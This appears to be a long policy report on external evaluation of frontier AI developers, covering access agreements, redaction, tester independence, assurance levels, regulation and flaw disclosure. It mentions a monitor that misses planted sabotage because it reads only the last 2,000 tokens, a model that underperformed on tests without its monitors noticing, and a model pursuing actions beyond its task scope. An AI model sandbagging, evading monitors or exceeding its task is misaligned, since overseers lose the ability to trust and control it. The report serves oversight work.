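A vague scope can lead to a dispute, as it did between Apollo Research and OpenAI. Apollo announced that it would assess models throughout training, evaluation and internal use, under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, without saying how many. Faisal reports that within three weeks the two sides were arguing over Meinke's complaint that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training.

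*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive result. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so it knew it was accepting less than it wanted. It's hard to judge from outside whether OpenAI narrowed the scope or Apollo expected too much from loose wording. But if Meinke's description is accurate, the limits don't fit a pilot whose announced subjects include models' behaviour in internal use.

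A better clause would be based on the claims the tester will check. For each claim, the agreement would name the models, dates and records she needs, and require her to report the claim as "not assessed" if the developer withholds them. It could also reserve perhaps a fifth of the time for unforeseen questions. The developer could still limit access, and the tester would not have to sign conclusions she had no means of reaching.

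### Who the testers are and who pays them

OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who works on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A developer needs some such check before it lets outsiders read its monitoring records, but it could also use the check to keep out the person most likely to find flaws. Confidentiality is a broad enough ground for a company to reject a researcher who has criticised it in public.

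The agreement can limit the developer's grounds for refusing a tester to a written list and let the testing organisation choose the replacement. If the organisation may publish how many people were refused, without naming them, readers can see whether the developer has been choosing its own testers.

Testers differ on whether to accept payment from developers. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Apollo Research generally asks to be paid at market value. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates outside its evaluation contracts. Apollo also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its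 outside testers and never makes payment depend on the results.

Refusing payment removes only some of the pressure on a tester to soften its findings. Transluce hopes to follow its pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but the details are still open, so it will be writing its report on OpenAI while OpenAI decides how much access to give it next time. A paid tester is in the same position and also has salaries to cover. Fixing the fee in advance helps a little. Settling the terms of the next assessment before the developer reads the first report would help more, because the developer could not then punish an unwelcome finding by offering less access.

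Goodfire's findings, by contrast, go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be valuable, but readers shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI. They also need to know about takeover talks, which can influence a tester long before any money is paid. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* have a heading for conflict disclosures.

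### Devices, observers and work for rivals

Transluce will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides on its own premises. This keeps confidential files off outside devices, but it also puts the tester's notes, early suspicions and draft conclusions on a machine that belongs to the company being tested. A developer that read them could prepare its explanation, or change the system, before the tester had finished documenting the problem.

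Using company employees as observers raises the same worry. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion was to have them watch the embedded teams as they worked. An observer may notice when a tester is about to copy something sensitive. But an engineer is less likely to admit to a tester that a safeguard is badly built if someone from the company is in the room.

Testers could work on the company's machines but keep their notes and drafts in an encrypted folder whose key the company does not hold. A member of the security staff from outside the team being examined could check each file before it left the building. That person could stop a file by giving written reasons, and would have a duty not to pass on its contents. The company could still spy on the notes through its own machines, so the contract has to forbid that as well.

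Reuters' sources also described a proposed rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Developers reasonably fear that evaluators will remember confidential information and take it to a rival. But the field is small, and a long ban would leave fewer evaluators available to other companies. Apollo's pilot uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months. A six-month cooling-off period afterwards would keep them out of rival companies for 36 person-months, 50% more than the assessment itself.

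The restriction does least harm if it applies only to the individuals who saw the secrets, so their organisation can send other staff elsewhere. It could also cover only embedded work on similar systems, so the testers could still study rivals' models through an ordinary account. It could end early when the developer releases the model, since some of the secrets will have lost their value by then. A developer that insists on a longer ban should pay the salaries of the people it keeps idle, which would also discourage it from asking for more than it needs.

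### What employees tell the testers

Employees know which problems the documents leave out. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR, adding that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to OpenAI's staff. Apollo may speak with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says testers can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

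Apollo cannot publish a finding based on a conversation alone, even an approved one. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it must either establish the finding independently or get a formal attestation, in which OpenAI confirms the point. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule is sensible because employees misremember, speculate and complain, and a company doesn't want their casual remarks reported as established fact. Conversations can still provide leads. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can ask for the monitoring records and, if they show a gap, publish the finding without an attestation. But if OpenAI refuses both the attestation and the records, readers learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something but not what the engineer said.

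The approved list is harder to defend. An employee with a serious worry about safety may not want the employer in the conversation. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers over alleged disclosures to METR. Few employers let staff decide which internal information to share with an outsider, even a well-intentioned tester. But Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing.

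Even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with a tester will probably say less to the next tester. An access agreement can reduce their fear of speaking by naming subjects that any employee may raise with the testers in private, such as monitoring failures or pressure to change a test result. The developer would promise not to punish anyone for doing so, and the testers would keep any trade secrets they heard confidential. The agreement should also state that it does not limit employees' legal protections for reporting wrongdoing.

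### What the developer can redact

A tester may not recognise which details in her report a rival would value, so the developer has good reason to read a draft. But those details may also make the report convincing. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

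Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI see the report before release and request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded tester sees is non-public, so the second ground could cover almost the whole report. Transluce lists OpenAI's right to request redactions among the important restrictions on its own editorial control, which suggests that it can't ignore a request.

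Apollo's terms are narrower in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is useful, but a breach would be hard to prove because it depends on the company's motive. A company that wants to hide an embarrassing result can cite confidentiality instead, since the result will usually contain something confidential.

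It would be safer to list the kinds of information that the developer may redact, such as working attacks, training methods and designs that a rival could copy. The agreement could then protect a minimum that the developer may never remove: the question, the number of trials, the result and the tester's confidence in it. Where a detail has to go, the tester can usually replace it with a more general one. Suppose a draft reads:

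> The monitor checks only the last 2,000 tokens of each transcript, and it missed 30 of 200 planted acts of sabotage.

The published version could be:

> One of the developer's monitors missed 30 of 200 planted acts of sabotage because of a design weakness, which we have described to the developer.

The revised sentence keeps the 15% failure rate, which customers and regulators need, and removes the design detail, which would help an attacker. Blacking out the original sentence would also have hidden the failure rate.

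Accuracy checks need a separate procedure from the confidentiality review. OpenAI's 2025 terms combined the two, and OpenAI had to approve the result. A developer that thinks the tester has misread a log should be able to say so, and the tester should correct real mistakes. A dispute about what the log means is not a question of secrecy, and the developer can publish its reply alongside the report.

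METR used a different procedure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. This procedure gives developers the full findings, including details that would help them repair a flaw, and gives the public a readable text without blacked-out passages. But a report written to leave out confidential information can look complete, so the tester has to point out what is missing.

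### Time for repairs, and models that are never released

OpenAI's September principles give developers time to fix problems before testers publish them. This delay is clearly justified for a prompt that defeats a safeguard, because attackers could start using it within minutes. It is less clearly justified for a finding about the developer's own work, such as Transluce concluding that OpenAI's tests for deception are too narrow. Publishing that conclusion would give attackers little to use, and a long delay would mostly spare OpenAI embarrassment.

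The agreement can therefore set two periods. A finding that someone could exploit can be published after the repair or on a final date that the parties choose before the test begins, whichever comes first. Any other finding can be published after the confidentiality check, which might take two weeks. If customers need either kind of finding to decide whether to use the model, it should be published no later than the model's release.

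Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about unreleased models. This is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms. A developer has commercial reasons for such a clause, because the results could reveal a coming product and how good it is, or start rumours about an experiment that the company will soon abandon. But ordinary customers can't test an internal model, so outsiders depend entirely on people like Transluce's staff to learn how it behaves. The public will see findings only about models that other researchers can already examine to some extent.

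OpenAI's 2025 contracts were more flexible on this point. They counted a model as non-public only if the company had not released it by the proposed publication date, so the same results became easier to publish after launch. Results about a model that was never released would stay restricted. A fair clause could end the restriction when the model is released or after a fixed period, perhaps six months, whichever came first.

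In the meantime, the tester could publish conclusions about the company that do not identify the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a precedent. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought. METR used its tests of those models to report publicly on the companies' risks, without tying the exercise to any model's release. METR still needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information, but the report shows that a developer can keep an internal model secret while some findings from testing it are published.

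### When the two sides disagree

Transluce takes a dispute first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers cannot use the redaction clause to withhold a finding from it.

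A developer prefers an internal route because it is quick and keeps the secrets in-house. For the tester, it means that a body within OpenAI's own structure makes the final decision about criticism of OpenAI. The committee may well be independent of the managers who ran the training, but its members still have a duty to the organisation whose secrets are at stake.

A neutral referee, such as a retired judge or a security expert, would be better for disputes about redaction. Both sides would approve the referee before the test, and the referee would sign the same confidentiality agreement as the tester. The referee would decide within about a week whether the disputed passage contains a genuine secret. Both sides also have to agree in advance what happens if there is no decision in time. Letting the tester publish her conclusion without the disputed evidence gives both sides a reason to settle,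 whereas requiring her to stay silent rewards the developer for stalling.

A tester who believes that a developer is ignoring an urgent risk to the public should be free to report it in confidence to the responsible government agency, regardless of the contract's terms on publication. A clause allowing this does not reveal secrets to competitors.

Even if a report gets through every dispute intact, it may not affect what the developer does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing new models. The agreement can require the developer to answer each major finding in writing, even if it doesn't accept the finding, before it releases the model or extends its use inside the company.

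### Is it enough to say what is missing?

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right and will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum operating conditions of an outside evaluation. These rights prevent the worst outcome, in which a developer restricts a test and then advertises the clean result. They also let readers compare developers and notice when one refuses what its rivals grant.

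But a reader who knows that a finding is missing still doesn't know whether it is unfavourable to the developer. Suppose 20 of 100 findings are unfavourable, and 30% of findings, favourable or not, contain a genuine trade secret. A developer that redacts only genuine secrets will redact 30 findings, six of them unfavourable. A less scrupulous developer that also redacts every other unfavourable finding will redact all 20 unfavourable findings and 24 favourable ones. The chance that a redacted finding is unfavourable then rises from 20% to 20 ÷ 44, or about 45%.

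The reader can't easily tell which kind of developer she is dealing with, because in a report with ten findings the first would redact about three and the second about four. She would be unfair to the honest developer if she treated every redaction as suspect, but trusting them all would reward the dishonest one.

The tester has seen the redacted material, so she can say whether it would make a reader more worried, less worried or neither. This reveals almost nothing a competitor could use. Apollo's terms seem to allow it, since Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. If the developer removes the evidence but leaves the conclusion, readers have to trust the tester's judgement, much as investors trust an auditor whose working papers they never see. That can be acceptable, but financial auditors work under detailed standards and can be sued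 for careless work, while AI testing has few comparable safeguards.

The arrangement would be stronger if a second outside reader, such as a government institute, read the complete report in confidence and stated publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. OpenAI's board committee will read Transluce's full findings, but it can't provide this reassurance because it would be vouching for a report about its own company.

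Where the developer refused access, no tester has seen the evidence, and a note about the refusal shows only that the question is open. The bar on publishing results about internal models is worse in one way, because the tester may know the answer and be unable to publish it. If Transluce found that an internal model regularly deceived its users, it could tell the board committee, but its public report would contain only results about released models. A statement of what was withheld can therefore adequately replace detailed evidence when the conclusion is public and someone independent has checked it, but not when the developer has kept the conclusion itself secret.

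## Judging whether an outside test supports its conclusions

A test report describes what a tester did with one version of a model, in a limited time and with limited access. Its readers usually want to know something broader. A customer wants to know whether the product is safe to connect to her company's email, and a regulator wants to know whether the developer is managing its risks. To answer either question from the report, readers have to judge how closely the tested system matches the one they are asking about, and whether the tester would have noticed any problem.

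### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, which cover only what the developer gives the tester. A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company's safeguards are good, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that they are very poor.

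| Level | Typical work | What a clean report supports | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks on one system, through an API, with some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
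| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with grey-box access, internal safety documents and staff interviews | The company did what it said in the areas the auditor sampled | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years, with white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | A major hidden training run or serious safety gap is unlikely | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or several parties working together | Several million dollars a year |
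| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including checks of the hardware | The company's claims hold even if it tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for leading developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

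At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks with API access she found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. If the developer then announces that auditors found the model safe against misuse by hackers, it has left out the length of the test, the type of access and the word "reliably".

AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 she accepts most of what it tells her. At AAL-2 she reruns a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of its release decisions, and compares statistical patterns in the outputs to check that customers are getting the model she tested. But she still assumes that nobody is trying to deceive her.

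The higher levels are expensive because the auditor no longer makes that assumption. At AAL-3, she checks how the company used its computing power, since a large hidden training run would leave some of it unaccounted for, and someone other than the company pays her. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China, so few customers will ever need it.

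An auditor can be right about one system and still mislead readers about the company as a whole, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a less guarded internal version with wider permissions. It may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that takes many steps. A secure API also doesn't prevent misuse if the company stores its weights on badly secured machines, because a thief can run the stolen weights without the filters.

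The levels are useful shorthand, but each combines time, access and methods that don't always occur together. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, for example, includes safety-case documents, which belong to AAL-2, but lasts only six weeks. A reader should judge a test by its weakest part, and keep in mind that many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit if audits became routine.

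### Minimum conditions for an outside test

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers independence, access and transparency. A developer with influence over a tester could shape the test's conclusion, and a tester with too little access could miss a flaw. Disclosing the test conditions lets readers see whether either happened.

These minimum conditions matter most when a test finds no vulnerabilities, because readers then have no attack to try for themselves and depend on the tester's independence and access. Meeting them doesn't make a test good, since an independent tester with full access can still ask the wrong questions.

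### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but not to use outside evaluators. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff. The Code expects these evaluators to have expertise in the risk, keep information secure and protect commercial secrets.

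A signatory can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through a full risk assessment. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

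The first exception avoids repeating tests, as long as the two models are comparable. The second is easier to abuse, because the company runs the search and decides who is qualified. A regulator can ask which evaluators the company approached, what terms it offered and why it turned them down. A developer can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

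California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in the report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by stating that it used none. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a provision for annual outside audits starting in 2030. New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on disclosure rather than compulsory audits. Legislators may change either law again, so the current text may differ from this description.

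In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies promise more than either state demands, but the promise is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
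- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The September text had no deadlines. On December 3, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs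 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The deadlines are in an awkward order, because auditors check a company against a stated standard, but companies can hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. If an auditor starts on December 31 and the committee meets on January 31, the directors will have at most a month of audit work to consider. A month is enough for AAL-1 but not for AAL-2, which takes months. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor has seen the new controls in operation.

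### Access is not yet evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a common criticism of developers' promises to outside testers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, makes a similar point in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He says giving an auditor a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving her nothing, because she can't get anything done. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

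Chiodo exaggerates, since an auditor with a specific question can search a million documents for the answer. Deeper access can also reverse a conclusion. Che and colleagues, for example, tampered with models and recovered biology knowledge that prompts had failed to reach. But their access produced evidence because they had a definite claim and several ways to test it. Readers learn little from seeing activations listed among the materials a tester received unless they also learn what she measured and which claim the measurement is evidence for or against.

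Readers can also ask whether the tester tried her method on known flaws. Suppose she searches monitoring records for sabotage and finds none. That result would mean a good deal if she had caught 18 of 20 invented cases that colleagues hid in the records, but very little if she had caught only three. Without such a trial, readers can't tell how likely her search was to find real sabotage.

What an outside test can show also depends on its purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. A tester who reruns the developer's own evaluations can catch a wrong score. But the rerun will have the same blind spots as the original, so a matching score isn't independent evidence that the model is safe.

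### Who chooses and checks the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points open.

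Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so the arrangement could work for AI, but a regulator inspects financial auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

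Under a different proposal, published in Tech Policy Press, leading developers would pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. Testers would then no longer depend on one client for their income. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so the fund would need independent trustees to choose the testers. Otherwise, a tester who embarrassed one member might still lose work from the others.

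Testers who work inside a company can lose their independence in a less formal way. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will become reluctant to criticise them. This worry is in tension with his demand for more access to people, because auditors can hardly question employees for months without getting to know them. An audit firm can rotate its embedded auditors and have a colleague who has never worked at the company review their conclusions.

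Accredited bodies already certify companies against general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. But a firm qualified to review management procedures may not know how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. In January, Brundage and colleagues called for a new accreditation programme, with specialist qualifications, for auditors of the most capable models.

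There has been some progress towards shared methods. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, an AI insurance and standards company. The service combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's data controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Nine national governments and the EU have been pooling methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public testing bodies that published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Neither effort licenses anyone to audit leading developers.

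Accreditation has its own risks. Test methods age quickly, so a certificate for mastering last year's methods could lead people to trust an auditor too much. An expensive scheme could also exclude small testing organisations, some of which have the most relevant experience. It seems better to accredit auditors for things that change slowly, such as independence, information security and honest reporting, and to review their technical methods for each audit.

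Even a well-qualified firm may lack some of the skills an audit needs. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, which would be very hard for a small organisation. Brundage and colleagues would instead let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. An audit report should therefore name the organisations that did each part of the work.

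### A reader's checklist

Apollo Research and AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before its release in September 2025. These tests are a good example because their limits are unusually well known. The table applies the checklist mainly to Apollo's test for deception.

| Item | What to look for | The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version tested | An exact version and its settings, and any changes since | A version from before release; readers need to know whether Anthropic changed it afterwards |
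| Access | What the tester could see and change, and what the developer refused | Too little to alter the model's suspicion of being in a test and measure the effect |
| Time | Working days with the final version, not the length of the contract | Less than a week |
| Safeguards | Which filters and refusals were on, and whether customers get the same ones | Less important here, because the question was whether the model itself was honest |
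| Redactions | What kind of material is missing, who removed it, and whether it would change the conclusion | The findings appeared in Anthropic's own system card, so readers would also want the testers' full reports |
| Payment | Fees, investments, other work for the developer, and hopes of future access | Apollo generally charges market rates; AISI is a government body |
| Negative result | What the tester would probably have caught, and what she could have missed | Apollo could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the low rate of deception |

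These tests fall short of AAL-1 on the time standard alone. They support the claim that experienced testers saw little deception in a few days, but not that the model was honest. Anthropic's own tests used far more prompts but had the same problem with test awareness.

The safeguards item needs care because the right settings depend on the question being tested. If the filters were on, a low rate of harmful answers doesn't show what a thief could do with stolen weights. Nor can readers conclude that the product is unsafe from a high rate measured with the filters off.

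The tester's identity can also affect the result. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so a tester can't rely on the reasoning to tell whether a model recognised her. A report should state whether the tester used an account and prompts that looked like a customer's.

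Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and a report is stronger when it combines designed tests with records of real use.

Test results that show no problem have become harder to interpret since Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. This happened when OpenAI pushed the model to evade them, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities in ordinary tests. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is now weak evidence that a model lacks them unless the tester checked that the model was trying, for example by fine-tuning it on similar tasks to see whether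 the score jumped.

Deliberate underperformance can't explain away evidence that a model behaved badly. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that Astra would still pursue actions outside the scope of its task. But a reader also needs to know how often this happened and whether the test resembled real use.

A reader can still use a report that has a gap in it. A customer can use the model for work where the untested failure would do little harm, and withhold access to email or payments until someone has tested that use. A director can ask for the unredacted report and a list of the claims the tester could not assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding, and a customer can write this into her contract. The developer would then have to tell her if it replaced the model or loosened a filter,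 and she would treat the old result as out of date until a tester had repeated the affected parts of the test.

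## Reporting a flaw in a closed model and getting it fixed

A researcher who finds a flaw through an ordinary account has no negotiated right to publish it. Her only contract with the developer is the terms of service, which often forbid the kind of probing that revealed the flaw. She therefore has to consider her legal position before she reports anything.

### What the terms and the law allow

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) compared six developers: OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. All six prohibited harmful or illegal content, which researchers often try to produce when testing safety. A company monitoring its users can't easily distinguish researchers from attackers, so it may suspend both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research, though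 this seems to have been uncommon. Researchers who tested whether Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images lost several paid accounts without a refund.

Some researchers also fear being prosecuted or sued. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and companies can sue under it for certain losses. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court decided that it would not be a crime under the Act for researchers to break websites' terms of service to look for discrimination. The Justice Department has said it will not bring charges over good-faith security research, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* recounts. But companies can still sue, and a test for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

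Researchers in Europe have little more legal certainty. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise attacks on information systems, but the Cyber Resilience Act only encourages them not to prosecute security researchers. The UK government plans to reform its computer-misuse law, but the proposed defence would cover about 300 of 69,600 researchers, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security-research policy.

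Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that security researchers won an exemption in 2015. In 2024, AI researchers asked for a similar one to cover tests for bias, harmful output and other problems outside security. The NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, supported their request, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

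In its *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing researchers permission to bypass copyright locks. It reasoned that the researchers' troubles come from companies' control of their own online services, and that this permission wouldn't reopen an account a company had closed. The Office also thought the research was unlikely to violate section 1201.

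According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office made clear that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using prompts to get past safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on how fast a user can send requests. This helps researchers only partly, because a person who opens a new account after a ban still breaks the terms of service, and the company could argue that she no longer has authorisation under the computer-misuse law.

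The U.S. Copyright Office's next round of exemptions is under way. On October 28, 2026, the Office said it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so security researchers will probably keep theirs until 2030. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a December 7 deadline for evidence supporting ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions, but does not specify whether any covers AI research. A new request would probably meet the same objection as in 2024 unless its supporters could point to research that section 1201 itself had prevented.

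### Safe harbours

If the main obstacle is a company's control of its own service, the company is best placed to remove it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who test in good faith: not to take them to court (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Researchers need both, because otherwise the company could suspend a researcher's account halfway through a test or sue her when she published.

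The technical promise is harder to keep because monitoring software has to infer a user's purpose from her requests. A developer could register researchers in advance, perhaps with universities vouching for them, but this would leave out anyone who finds a flaw by accident. A fast appeals process would help them, but they would still lose access while they waited. For a public testing event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI provided special APIs that did not ban users for inappropriate prompts.

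A safe harbour also needs a definition of good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. A disclosure guide from five government agencies includes a model clause that, according to *Policy Pulse*, protects researchers who make a "good-faith effort to comply". Under this wording, a researcher who broke a rule by honest mistake would still be protected.

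Few developers offer researchers much protection. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that only two of six developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an explicit safe harbour, and it covered security research. It was unclear whether any of the six protected people who reported safety problems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour covering both safety and security research on AI. It protects a researcher only if the company whose model she tests has chosen to adopt it. She should check the company's current policy before she starts and keep a dated copy.

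### Disclosure in software and in AI

Coordinated disclosure is the software industry's compromise between secrecy and publication. A researcher reports a bug privately to the software's maker, which confirms it and releases a patch. The researcher then publishes the details, often with a public identifier such as the CVE number of the vLLM bug. If the company does nothing, she publishes after a deadline, commonly 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could keep a bug secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

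Bug reporting works well when anyone can check whether a particular version of a program has the bug. A model's flaws are harder to confirm because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a flaw appears in 30% of trials, a developer who tries the reported prompt twice has a 49% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might close the report.

Version changes also make reporting harder. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers of an online service often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders may not be able to reproduce a problem after the developer changes the system. A fix may also stop the reported prompt from working without removing the underlying weakness, so publishing the exact prompt can still help attackers after the repair.

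The usual steps need some adjustment for AI:

1. Record the model, version, date, settings and location, and whether access was through the website, the API or another company's product. Keep the full transcript.
2. Repeat the test in fresh conversations, and count both the failures and the trials. A single screenshot doesn't show how often the flaw occurs.
3. Report privately, with the count, the likely harm and a proposed publication date.
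4. The developer reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and assigns it to someone. This is triage.
5. The developer makes a repair, often a quick one followed by a more lasting one.
6. Both sides retest with the original prompt, with rewordings, and with harmless requests that the repair might have affected.
7. The researcher publishes the failure rates, the versions and the kind of repair, leaving out any text that would still work as an attack.

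*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also stresses checking that a fix creates no new problems. It argues that testing is merely a performance unless someone tracks the flaws, repairs them and checks the repairs.

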